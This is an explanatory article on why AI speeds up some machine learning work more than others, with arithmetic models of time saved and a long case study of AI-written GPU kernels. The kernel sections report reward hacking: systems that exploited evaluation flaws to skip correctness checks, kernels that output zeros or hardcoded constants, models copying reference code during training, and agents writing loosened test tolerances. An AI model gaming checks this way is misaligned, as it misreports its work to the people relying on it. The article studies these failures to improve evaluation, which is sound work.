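# Cases that do not fit the verifiability and feedback-loop explanation of AI speedups in machine learning work

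## The explanation under test: easy checking and fast feedback

Machine learning (ML) is the branch of computing in which people build programs by fitting them to data instead of writing every rule by hand. ML researchers read papers, design experiments, write and debug code, monitor training runs, interpret results and write them up. Over the past few years, they have handed parts of this work to AI assistants. Most of these are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce prose and code on request. Newer ones work as agents, which can also run commands, read the output and continue on their own.

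With AI, people finish some tasks several times faster and others hardly faster at all, and in at least one careful experiment they took longer. The usual explanation, called the task-property explanation, is that AI speeds up work most when it is easy to tell whether the result is right and feedback comes quickly. This fits much of everyday experience, but it is loose enough that two people can agree on it while meaning quite different things.

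People expected something like this before anyone could measure it. For *Automation of AI R&D*, David Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, about which parts of AI research and development (R&D) would be automated over the next five years. All eight expected implementation work, such as coding and debugging, to be automated before hypothesis creation or the analysis of results. Owen's summary puts debugging among the easier things to automate partly because a fix is "easier to verify, so reliability is less crucial". The four interviewees who brought up reliability all warned that the gain may disappear if someone has to spend a long time inspecting unreliable AI work.

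Eight forecasts are weak evidence, and the interviewees also gave reasons that have little to do with checking, such as novelty and depth of reasoning. Still, some of their placements are interesting in hindsight. Performance engineering (making existing code use less time or memory) ended up under "unclear", and several interviewees treated formal write-ups such as research papers as an afterthought.

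### Terms

Speedup here means the time a person would need for a task without AI, divided by the time the same person needs with it. If a two-hour task takes one hour with AI, the speedup is 2. A value below 1 is a slowdown. The time without AI, or human baseline, depends on the person. A specialist and a newcomer can get identical output from the same model but very different speedups, because the specialist would have needed far less time without AI.

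Verifiability is how easily, quickly and reliably someone can judge whether a finished result is right. A check is the procedure they use, such as a test suite (a collection of small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected output), a benchmark script or a person reading the result. Soundness is the degree to which passing the check means the result is correct.

A task can be easy to verify even when the check actually used is unsound. For example, a short program can test a sorting function on ten thousand random lists, but if the check has only three fixed examples, a function that just stores those three answers will pass. Checks can also reject correct solutions. *Veritas* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks for agents working at a computer's command line, the official checks err more often by accepting wrong solutions, while checks written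 by an AI system mainly err by rejecting correct ones. These errors affect measured speedups differently, since rejecting correct work adds to the measured time, while accepting wrong work makes the speedup look larger.

A feedback loop is the cycle of trying something, seeing the outcome and trying again, and its length is the time one round takes. Fast loops usually come with easy checks, so people combine them into one explanation. But a long training run can take three weeks to produce a trustworthy number, and a reader can judge a paragraph in ten seconds while a second reader disagrees. For judgments about which research directions are worth pursuing, the loop may take years. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) recounts a common worry about such judgments, that even peer review often can't settle how much an idea will matter.

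### The training claim: where models become skilled

The best-known statement of the explanation is AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei observes that some answers, such as the solution to a sudoku, take much less work to check than to find. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as long as computing it. Other tasks can take longer to check than to do, such as fact-checking an essay compared with writing it. Similarly, a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second to propose but would take years to test for health benefits.

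From this Wei gets what he calls verifier's law: the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI on that task, and the one rises in proportion to the other. He adds a stronger prediction, that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Verifiability in his sense has five parts:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
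- Speed: it takes a few seconds to verify any given solution.
- Scalability: many solutions can go through verification at the same time.
- Low noise: the verdict tracks the quality of the solution as tightly as possible.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem, beyond a bare pass or fail.

In *Verifiability* (November 2025, quoted in Simon Willison (2025)), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy argues that the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task around 1980 was whether someone could write down the rules for it. With neural networks, he argues, the best predictor is whether someone can verify the task, because a model can then practise it. Practice requires an environment that is resettable (the model can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each one). On tasks without those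 features, models have to rely on imitation or on skills that happen to carry over from elsewhere. Karpathy later added further factors to this account.

Both statements concern training, and they rest on roughly the following argument. AI companies improve models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, the attempt is scored, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes far more attempts than people could grade, so a program has to do the scoring. The better the score tracks real quality, the more the model learns from each attempt, so models improve fastest on the kinds of task that a program can score well. The argument also relies on the usually unstated premise that the skill carries over from the scored exercises to the messier version of the task that people want done.

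Wei's evidence for the law is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify, and that models have solved most of them so far. But Wei also points out that a benchmark without an objective, fast, scalable and low-noise check would struggle to become popular. If so, the hard-to-check tasks needed for an informative comparison mostly never got a benchmark, which weakens the evidence.

The strong prediction also has a counterexample. Alperen Keles (2025), in *Verification is Not the Silver Bullet*, considers prime factorization, the task of finding the prime numbers that multiply to a given number. An answer is very easy to check by multiplying, but a wrong answer gives no information about how wrong it is, and nobody knows of a pattern that a model could learn by practising. In chess or programming, one can compare two attempts and learn something from the difference. Keles concludes that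 what matters is verifiable progress. Wei could reply that factoring large numbers isn't "possible to solve" in his sense, but then his claim depends heavily on what that phrase means. A better reply is that factoring fails his condition of continuous reward. Wei treats that condition as dispensable, since most benchmarks lack continuous reward and averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples makes up for it. Factoring suggests that averaging is sometimes not enough.

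There is also an unstated premise that results on tasks a program can score carry over to work in the field. METR (2025), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, hypothesized that if AI systems are much more capable on such tasks, the scores will overstate how useful the systems are in the field, where people often give them work that no program can score. To test this, METR had agents attempt open-source software tasks and graded the results both with automatic tests and by hand.

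### The use claim: where people save time

The other claim is about a person trying to get something finished. It doesn't need any theory of training.

AI output is sometimes wrong, and nobody knows beforehand which outputs are wrong. So whoever is responsible for the work checks it against an acceptance bar, the standard it must meet before they will use it. Asking for the work, waiting for it and checking it all take time, even when the model generates output quickly. If the check fails, somebody has to repair the work or redo it. The time saved should therefore be large where checking is much faster than doing the job, and small or negative where checking takes about as long.

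Keles gave an early version of this explanation in *Verifiability is the Limit* (March 2025). He argues that programmers can have an LLM write code but can only push verification "up to a different layer", because even LLM-written tests mean little until a person confirms that they match the intention. His main example is that a generated web page can be checked by looking at it, whereas checking a web server requires inventing test inputs, sending them, perhaps setting up temporary data, and inspecting the replies. Keles thinks this is why LLMs had taken off for interfaces and much less for servers, even though there is plenty of public code of both kinds for training. He concedes that his evidence is anecdotal and that shiny interfaces attract attention for other reasons.

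The example is more useful than Keles makes it, because the training claim and the use claim imply different results for it. He remarks that automatic tests for interfaces have been a problem for thirty years, while tests for servers are comparatively easy to write. A model would therefore get better practice on servers during training, but a person using the model can check an interface more easily. If LLMs did help most with interfaces in early 2025, that supports the use claim and counts slightly against the training claim.

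*How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) reports an earlier study of people coding with Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type. The participants later annotated their own sessions, and by their account they spent an average of 22.4% of the time thinking about and verifying suggestions. Some verification happened after they had accepted a suggestion. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) makes a stronger claim about research work. It argues, without measuring it, that reviewing a 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct logic that the writer already knows. This assumes that the reviewer reads every line, which a good test suite makes unnecessary.

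People conflate the two claims partly because easy checking often helps both in training and at run time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes both benefits in its 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering). Easy checking helps companies train models, and it also helps a model at run time, when it can write a test suite, see what fails, fix it and repeat for days. Even Wei's main example, Google's AlphaEvolve, gets its results from search at run time. It generates candidate solutions to a single problem, such as fitting eleven hexagons into the smallest possible larger one, scores them and keeps improving on them.

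The post sorts tasks into those the model can check for itself, those a company can check during training but the model can't check while working, and those that are hard to check at all. The author's impression is that the big drop in performance comes between the first group and the other two. If that's right, being able to check the work while doing it matters more than having had a check in training. The supporting numbers are one experienced user's estimates. On easily checked software tasks that need no new ideas, the length of task that models complete half the time seemed to be around 20 times longer than on METR's standard tasks, while the author had expected it to be 4 times longer.

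By the same account, little ML research offers both easy checking and fast feedback. Writing a faster version of a precisely specified experiment does, since researchers can compare it with a slow version known to be correct. So do well-specified internal tools and prompting experiments with a cheap benchmark. Tuning a full-scale training run mostly doesn't, since finding out whether a change worked requires an expensive experiment.

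### A time account

The use claim becomes easier to test once there is some arithmetic attached. The following formula is this reference's own simplification:

time with AI = specifying + waiting + checking + (chance of failure × time to redo by hand)

Suppose a task takes 120 minutes by hand. With a model, giving instructions takes 10 minutes, waiting takes 5 and checking takes 5, and the result is good 80% of the time. Otherwise the person does the whole task by hand, which adds 0.2 × 120 = 24 minutes on average. The total is 44 minutes, a speedup of 2.7. If checking takes 40 minutes instead and nothing else changes, the total rises to 79 minutes and the speedup falls to 1.5.

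| Time by hand | Checking | Success rate | Time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 min | 5 min | 80% | 44 min | 2.7 |
| 120 min | 40 min | 80% | 79 min | 1.5 |
| 120 min | 5 min | 100% | 20 min | 6.0 |
| 120 min | 40 min | 100% | 55 min | 2.2 |
| 60 min | 5 min | 80% | 32 min | 1.9 |
| 60 min | 40 min | 80% | 67 min | 0.9 |

With slow checking, a model that never fails gives a speedup of 2.2, less than the 2.7 from the fallible model with quick checking. The bottom rows show the same overheads for someone who works twice as fast by hand. With slow checking, that person loses time by using AI. In general, AI saves time only if the success rate exceeds the overhead (specifying, waiting and checking) divided by the time by hand. For the 120-minute task, the success rate must exceed 17% with quick checking and 46% with slow.

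Even if checking took no time and the model were perfect, the person would still spend 15 minutes specifying the task and waiting, so the speedup could not exceed 8x. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes the point more generally. It scores verifiability from 0 to 1 and argues that even at a score of 1, a person must still put effort into specifying whatever is new about the task, because being able to recognise a correct output doesn't tell them what to ask for.

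OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar formula to measured data. Professionals in 44 occupations supplied tasks, and experts compared the models' work with human work. The estimated time with AI is the model's time, plus the expert's review time, plus the human's full time multiplied by the chance that the model's version doesn't win. On 220 tasks, the human took 404 minutes on average and the review took 109. GPT-5 alone was 90 times faster than the human, but its work won 39% of comparisons, and the speedup after review and redoing was 1.12. The older GPT-4o was 327 times faster alone, but it won only 12.5% of comparisons and its speedup was 0.87, a slowdown.

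These figures are rough. The professionals reported their own times, and the formula leaves out the time spent specifying a task, because each GDPval task arrives with its full context. That omission could overstate the speedup, but the formula also counts every loss as a complete redo, which could understate it, since the most common verdict on GPT-5's losing work was "acceptable but subpar". The ceiling depends on fewer assumptions. Solomon Shalom Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that with 109 minutes of review, even a flawless model as fast as GPT-5 could speed up the work at most 3.6 times.

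Feedback loops become relevant when people retry instead of giving up. Suppose the person in the 120-minute example asks again after each failed check, every attempt has the same 80% chance of success, and a new round requires waiting and checking but no new instructions. The task then takes 1.25 rounds on average. With 5-minute checks, the total falls to 22.5 minutes, a speedup of 5.3. With 40-minute checks, it falls to about 66 minutes, a speedup of 1.8. Retrying nearly doubles the speedup where the loop is short and increases it by a fifth where the loop is long. If the check is a script that the agent can run itself, the person is not needed for most rounds, which is the situation Redwood Research describes. The assumption of equal chances is optimistic, since a model that misunderstood the task once may well misunderstand it again.

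The formula also depends on the check catching every failure. In an example from Lijo, two analysts use the same model to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, doesn't check it and finishes in 6 minutes. The second analyst's measured speedup is 15, but the brief goes out with two errors.

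Lijo wants every time saving reported together with the extra errors that got through, and proposes a break-even defect cost, which is the minutes saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. The worker who saves the time may not be the person who has to deal with the error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how hard to verify and an institution with its own gains and losses, and finds that the quality of the work can fall even when the worker behaves rationally.

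Lijo's own model of checking complicates the use claim. In it, a careful worker checks until further checking takes more effort than it is likely to save. Under his assumptions, as long as an AI model makes enough errors to be worth checking, a better one speeds up the work but doesn't lower the rate at which errors get through. Easier checking is one of the few things that does lower it. The exact result depends on a particular assumption about how quickly people find errors, and under other assumptions it holds only approximately or fails. He tested a related prediction on an AI reviewer checking AI-written briefs. When he told the reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Whether people would do the same is an open question,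 though it would be surprising if they never did.

### What would count as an anomaly

If the training claim holds, models should be most skilled at the kinds of task that a program can score quickly, accurately and with partial credit, and should lag elsewhere. This claim doesn't directly predict time saved, because a particular person may still do a task faster alone even when a model is excellent at it. If the use claim holds, speedup should rise as checking takes less time relative to doing the task without AI, and should approach or drop below 1 where checking takes nearly as long as the work.

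An anomaly is a case whose measured speedup, or quality at a given speed, differs from what the task-property explanation predicts. Examples are an easily checked task with a low speedup and a hard-to-check task with a high one. A case is also an anomaly if the speedup matches the prediction but much of the accepted work turns out to be wrong, because then the easy check wasn't measuring what people thought it was. These comparisons are valid only if the standard for accepting work stays the same, since someone who finishes sooner by accepting worse work is doing a different task.

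We also have to judge whether a task is easy to check before seeing how well AI does on it. Otherwise we could attribute every failure to the task being hard to check, and no result could count against the explanation. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce one published AI safety experiment, with three attempts each, and scored the code against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded pass or fail, although scores on the 14 requirements had been improving since GPT-3.5. In 2023, the attempts were so poor that a check could hardly have distinguished between them, so the task would have looked unverifiable. This is one task with a homemade checklist, but it shows how a judgment about a task can really be a judgment about the models available at the time.

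Three cases look like anomalies at first sight:

- GPU kernel optimization, which means speeding up the small programs (kernels) that run on graphics processors, allows automatic checks of both correctness and speed, yet the checks people actually use are often bad.
- Paper writing has no cheap check for whether a paper is any good, yet researchers who use AI turn out more papers.
- Experienced open-source developers, working on familiar and well-tested code with the tools of early 2025, took 19% longer when METR's experiment allowed them AI than when it didn't.

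## GPU kernel optimization: easy to check, often checked badly

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of small calculations at once. This suits neural networks, which mostly multiply and add large grids of numbers. A kernel is a small program that performs one of these operations on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Programmers usually write kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

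The simplest way to multiply two matrices on a GPU is to have each of its many parallel threads compute one cell of the output. The thread multiplies a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, number by number, and stores the sum of the products. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) shows that even this textbook version depends on several assumptions. The matrices must already be in the GPU's own memory, in the expected layout and with the stated dimensions. The number of output cells must also be a multiple of 1,024, because the threads start in blocks of that size and any leftover cells never get a value.

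Fast kernels are much harder to write. They cut the matrices into tiles, keep some values in small, fast memory shared by groups of threads, and make threads wait for one another at certain points. If the programmer forgets one of those waits, two threads may use the same memory in the wrong order, and the kernel may give wrong answers on only some runs.

Most ML researchers never write a kernel, because PyTorch, a library for building models, picks a ready-made one for each operation. But a new operation may not have a fast kernel. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford post that introduces a benchmark for AI-written kernels, describes a hypothetical researcher with a promising new form of attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. The prototype runs five times slower than ordinary attention, so the researcher spends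 weeks writing kernels before the idea gets a fair test. The post also notes that FlashAttention, a fast kernel for ordinary attention, came out five years after the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. After Nvidia released its Hopper chips, adapting the kernel to them took another two years.

So the human baseline is long, which favours AI in the time account, and few people have the skill.

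Kernel researchers use "speedup" to mean how many times faster a new kernel runs than a reference program. Below, "runtime gain" means that ratio, and "speedup" still means human time saved. A kernel can have a runtime gain of 3 even if its programmer took longer to write it with AI than without.

### The check in KernelBench

The obvious way to check a kernel is to run it and a trusted reference on the same inputs, compare the outputs, and time both. This seems to meet nearly all of Wei's conditions for easy verification. People agree on what the right output is, a run takes little time, many kernels can be checked in parallel with enough GPUs, and runtime gives a continuous score. Profilers, which show where a program spends its time, also help an agent decide what to try next. The Stanford group made this argument when it introduced KernelBench, describing kernel writing as a task with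 strong verification and clear feedback. The problem turned out to be the remaining condition, low noise, which requires the verdict to track the kernel's real quality.

KernelBench has 250 tasks. In each, the model receives a piece of PyTorch code and must return a version that computes the same thing faster.

| Level | Tasks | What the model must speed up | Best first attempt | After rounds of feedback |
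|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | One operation, e.g. a matrix multiplication | 12% | 43% |
| 2 | 100 | Three to six operations in a row | 36% | 72% |
| 3 | 50 | A whole model architecture | 12% | 18% |

The percentages are the share of tasks on which the model's kernel was both correct and faster than PyTorch. The benchmark's score generalises this:

fast_p = (1/N) × the number of tasks where the kernel is correct and its runtime gain exceeds p

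Here N is the number of tasks, and incorrect kernels don't count, however fast they are. If a model attempts ten tasks, gets six right, beats PyTorch on two of those six and is three times as fast as PyTorch on one of those two, then fast_0 is 60%, fast_1 is 20% and fast_2 is 10%.

The improvement in the last column is good evidence for the feedback-loop half of the task-property explanation. Models got much better when they could see error messages and timings and try again. Trying many times without feedback also helped, raising DeepSeek-V3's Level 2 result from 4% with one attempt to 37% with the best of 100. But on 34 variants of one Level 1 operation, the model never produced a correct kernel in 100 attempts.

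Everything depends on what "correct" means, though. In the original version, the checker drew five sets of random inputs, all of the same fixed shape, and compared the kernel's outputs with PyTorch's. It accepted an output x as matching the reference y if

|x − y| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |y|

The two terms are the absolute and relative tolerances. The Stanford group used only five inputs to keep evaluation quick. The tolerance allowed for lower-precision arithmetic and alternative algorithms, and a fixed shape was enough because the group aimed to produce specialised kernels cheaply.

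### How a kernel that does nothing can pass

Suppose every number in the reference output lies between −0.01 and 0.01. A kernel that ignores its input and returns only zeros has an error of at most 0.01 on each number, so it passes on the absolute tolerance alone. It is also extremely fast because it computes nothing, so a benchmark that rewards speed will rank it above every kernel that does the computation.

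Martínez and Sorensen found that an all-zero output passes KernelBench's softmax test. Softmax, a common operation in neural networks, turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Each row in the task has 393,216 inputs between 0 and 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each input, giving values between 1 and 2.72, and divides each value by their sum. The sum is at least 393,216, so no output can exceed 2.72 / 393,216, or about 0.000007. They examined a later version of the benchmark with a tolerance of 0.0001, a hundred times stricter than the original, but all zeros still pass because every correct output is within that tolerance of zero.

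Running more tests of the same kind would not help. The bound holds for every input the checker could draw, so the checker would accept the zeros on a thousand random inputs just as it does on five. Testing with a shorter row or a wider range of inputs would expose the kernel immediately.

METR found many such tasks when it re-evaluated KernelBench in February 2025. Its quality filters removed 43 tasks, and Stanford's *KernelBench v0.1* lists the reasons. In some tasks, the outputs were within 0.01 of zero, as in the example above. In others, they barely changed from one random seed to the next or were uniform along a whole axis, so a kernel could pass by returning the same values every time. Some calculations reduced to a constant, such as the average of a softmax over n numbers, which is always 1/n. A few recurrent networks (models that process a sequence step by step) carried their internal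 state over from one call to the next.

METR also added tasks of its own and reported an average runtime gain of 1.81x with models from early 2025. By early 2026, according to Martínez and Sorensen, many approaches could pass a large majority of the Level 1 tasks, and the focus had moved to kernel speed. They think correctness got too little attention.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that translated PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and then improved them by evolutionary search, in which LLMs proposed variations on the best kernels so far. The company claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch on common operations. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported speedups of up to 381x for one operation and 147x for another. They released an archive of about 30,000 kernels, which they described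 as verified.

The same announcement gave a median gain of 1.34x across all 250 tasks, far below the headline figure, and the gap could have been a warning sign. Experts have tuned the standard kernels for years, so a few enormous gains on easy-to-describe operations are more likely to come from faulty measurement than from a breakthrough.

Outsiders couldn't reproduce the gains. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that the system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory. In a number of cases, this let a kernel skip the correctness check. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes a statement the company issued by 24 February, which confirmed the flaw, admitted that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, apologised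 and promised a revision.

Before the announcement, Sakana AI had already thrown out some early results because its system had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run. It fixed that fault in its check but published with another one still there. People who have caught one cheat may well trust the repaired check more than they should.

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published a revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in which an improved system achieved an average speedup of 3.13x on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average fell to 1.49x when they excluded every task they considered contaminated. Just three false speedups of 100x among 200 tasks would raise the average by about 1.5.

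In one of their two worked examples, with a gain of almost 124x, the task applied softmax to a single number, which always gives 1. The kernel had the 1 written into it and skipped most of the calculation. In the other, with a gain of 51x, the task was to multiply a matrix by a diagonal one (a matrix with zeros everywhere except on the diagonal). The PyTorch reference built the whole diagonal matrix, zeros included, while the kernel just scaled each row. This is a legitimate optimization, but the reference was wasteful, so the comparison exaggerated how much a competent engineer would gain.

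The Stanford group had earlier presented the same trick as an interesting discovery, with a gain of more than 12x. A model that notices wasted work has done something useful, but anyone who knew PyTorch well could have removed the waste with a small edit to the PyTorch code. The correctness check doesn't measure how good the baseline was.

The 1.49x figure is also less certain than it looks. The revised study lists more than 80 of the 200 tasks as compromised, most of them only because an LLM judged the reference code inefficient, and a different judge would have marked a different set. Still, a system that makes ordinary operations about 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch does, for an estimated $5 in model fees and under two hours on four GPUs per kernel, would be useful if the kernels work.

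Lange and colleagues also tried some kernels on input shapes that the search had never seen. The gains persisted on a block from a standard image model but shrank on two simpler operations, which suggests that the search had fitted those kernels to the test shape. This may not matter to a company that always uses the same shape, but the maintainers of a general-purpose library would have to reject those kernels.

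Researchers still use the archive, with precautions. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a newer system with it on 59 problems. For each problem, the paper uses the fastest kernel that the archive lists as correct, after discarding any that game the test or merely call PyTorch. A year after the correction, a serious comparison still had to recheck the archive's verdicts.

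### Repairing the check

KernelBench v0.1, released later in 2025, fixed many of these problems. The Stanford group repaired or replaced the faulty tasks, added an option for more varied random inputs, and enlarged tasks that finished too quickly. One task had taken only 0.013 milliseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch any kernel hid the differences between good and bad ones. The enlarged version takes about 7 milliseconds.

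The most interesting addition is a check on whether a kernel's measured runtime is physically possible. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second at the relevant precision, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. If a kernel appears to finish sooner, it either skipped work or distorted the timing measurement. The check takes little computation, but because it ignores the output, it misses a wrong kernel that runs at a believable speed.

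The group also listed the kinds of reward hacking it had seen, in which solutions scored well on the check without doing the intended work. Some called PyTorch's existing kernels instead of writing one. Others contained a real kernel that the program never used. Some did nothing and passed because the checker read the correct answer that the reference had left in memory, and others interfered with the timing so that the run looked shorter than it was. The group advised people to inspect high-scoring kernels by hand even after all the automatic checks, and called designing a reward that resists such exploits "an open problem".

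Hand inspection needs someone who can read GPU code, which is the scarce skill that the automatic check was supposed to make unnecessary.

Unsound checks do even more damage in training. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write kernels, rewarding each kernel for correctness and speed. In early experiments, a smaller model often just called or copied the PyTorch reference. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model is too weak to write correct kernels, these hacks may be the only answers that earn any reward, so training reinforces them heavily.

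They switched to a stronger starting model, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. On tasks that combined several operations, the stronger model rewrote the trivial ones and left the compute-heavy one to PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's operators. With these rules in place, the share of test tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% before training to 82% after, and the average speedup rose from 0.53x to 1.10x. Both figures are based on the best result from 16 parallel attempts of eight rounds each.

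This result supports the previous section's claim that training makes models skilled where a program can score their work, but the model learned the task only after people had closed off easier ways to get a high score. Before that, reinforcement learning was teaching it to pass the check rather than to do the task.

Feedback also helped here. With the same budget of 128 kernels per task, the trained model reached 1.10x when it could revise its work over eight rounds and 0.65x when it made 128 separate first attempts.

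### What still gets through

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested the usual kind of check, which uses one fixed shape and a loose tolerance, on 24 kernels. Of these, 15 were correct and 9 contained deliberate mistakes of a kind LLMs are known to make when copying a formula, such as leaving out a square root or a factor of one half. All 9 faulty kernels passed the check.

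Then he used fuzzing, which automatically generates many varied inputs, including awkward ones, to provoke failures. He ran each kernel on 30 random cases for each of two number formats and compared its outputs with those of a slower, high-precision calculation. Fuzzing caught all 9 faulty kernels and rejected none of the correct ones. With one more faulty kernel and one more correct one, the verdicts were the same on five types of GPU.

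The mistakes fell into two groups. Some kernels were missing a constant, which makes the output wrong for inputs of almost any shape. The tests missed this because their tolerance was wider than the error, so a stricter tolerance would catch it. Other mistakes appear only at particular sizes, and catching them requires test inputs that include those sizes. A faulty softmax kernel failed 6 of 10 tests when the shapes included awkward sizes such as 3, but passed all 10 when every shape was regular.

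Sarkar planted the bugs himself, so his study doesn't measure how often real AI-written kernels contain them. He also knew what kinds of mistake the fuzzer had to find, which makes its perfect score less impressive. But the corpus shows that plainly wrong kernels can pass a common kind of check, and that a much better check needs no human judgment for each kernel once someone has written the reference and described the valid input shapes.

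Martínez and Sorensen audited the repaired KernelBench v0.1 and found the same weakness. On the softmax task, it accepted a kernel that left half the output positions unwritten, another that stored every value one position too far along, and a third that lacked a barrier to make threads wait for one another. The benchmark also rejected correct work. The textbook matrix kernel described at the start of this section failed one task with an error of 53.5, where the outputs were of order one. The kernel added about a million products from left to right, while PyTorch adds them in a different order, so rounding errors accumulated differently. A more careful summation method reduced the difference to about 0.03 without changing the underlying algorithm.

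No single tolerance works for every task. A tolerance loose enough to allow legitimate rounding differences on one task is far too loose on another where every correct answer is close to zero.

Their remedy is formal verification, in which a program checks a mathematical proof that the kernel does what its specification requires for every possible input. Using AI agents, they produced verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks. The proof covers the exact output for 14 tasks. For the other 86, it shows that the kernel computes the right formula but sets no limit on rounding error.

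Even this left a lot of work for people. Early on, the agents kept submitting what Martínez and Sorensen call "phony" solutions, including thin wrappers around the PyTorch reference and their own test scripts with tolerances loose enough to pass. These took up a significant share of the reviewers' time until explicit rules banned them. A human still had to read each specification, because a proof of the wrong statement is worthless. Martínez and Sorensen also say that most of the resulting kernels were slower than they could have been. For now, a nearly sound check requires human effort and sacrifices some of the speed that people wanted.

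### Gains that held up

AI can still make code faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and turns to evidence from inside the company. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, which is close to kernel work, each new model is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make it faster. According to an Anthropic post reproduced by the news aggregator PulseAugur, a skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3x in May 2025 (the post says 2024, which must be a slip, since the model wasn't out yet), and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026.

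These gains measure how much faster the code runs, so they can't be converted directly into a speedup of the work. Opus 4 fell short of what a skilled person reaches within a working day. Mythos Preview went far past it, but nobody has reported how long a person would need to reach 52x, or whether anyone could. Anthropic also runs this test on its own models, and the post doesn't explain how the company makes sure that the faster code still trains an equally good model. A gain that large suggests that the starting code was inefficient. Even so, scores on the same test rose from below the human mark to more than ten times that mark in eleven months, and only a very loose check could explain the whole rise.

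A contest at the MLSys conference in May 2026 supplied better evidence on checking, because the organisers judged correctness and speed themselves. Teams submitted kernels for running language models on Nvidia's newest chips. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (*SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, 2026) won three awards in a field of 245 submissions with code written entirely by AI agents. The agents first wrote a correct version in Triton, a simpler language for kernels, then translated it into CUDA and repeatedly measured and revised it. In one entry, people suggested what to try next, often in a single sentence, and never opened the code. Another entry, which had no such guidance, placed first in its track, ahead of the guided one.

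This is a winning team's own account of a small sample, and the team calls the results one data point. The team did not report how long the work took, with or without agents. Kamahori and colleagues say the human work goes toward deciding what "correct" and "fast" should mean for a given target, and the contest organisers had already done much of that for them.

Google's AlphaEvolve, the search system that Wei also uses as an example, is still the clearest case involving a production kernel. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made a matrix multiplication kernel used in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The company also said the system shortened such work from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Few sources in this area address human time, but this claim comes from the developer, not from a controlled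 comparison.

Google avoided the trouble that Sakana AI ran into by letting AlphaEvolve change only how the kernel divided the matrices into tiles. Every way of tiling gives the same mathematical result, so the search could not speed up the kernel by making it compute something else, and Google only had to measure the runtime. The 23% speedup also looks tiny next to 381x, but a small gain is roughly what one would expect when experts have already tuned the baseline kernel.

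### What an undetected error costs

The time account in the previous section assumed that the check catches every failure. Kernels show what happens otherwise, and the fix is to add one more term:

chance of an undetected error × time to deal with it later

As an invented example, suppose an engineer needs 40 hours to write a kernel by hand and 4 hours with an agent, including specifying the task, waiting and running a quick automatic check. If every kernel passes the check, the measured speedup is 10. Now suppose that 10% of the accepted kernels are wrong. If tracing each error and repairing the damage takes 60 hours, the average time per kernel rises to 10 hours and the real speedup falls to 4. If each faulty kernel instead ends up in a training run and wastes 400 hours of people's time, the average is 44 hours, which is longer than writing the kernel by hand. The real speedup can therefore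 depend heavily on errors that the check misses.

| Check | Undetected errors | Later cost of each | Average time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0% | – | 4 h | 10 |
| Quick | 10% | 60 h | 10 h | 4.0 |
| Quick | 10% | 400 h | 44 h | 0.9 |
| Stricter, 3 h longer | 1% | 60 h | 7.6 h | 5.3 |
| Stricter, 3 h longer | 1% | 400 h | 11 h | 3.6 |

The stricter check makes the work look slower, because the measured time is 7 hours instead of 4. It is still the better choice in both cases, and in the more expensive one it turns a loss into a large gain. Fuzzing like Sarkar's is attractive because most of the extra time is machine time.

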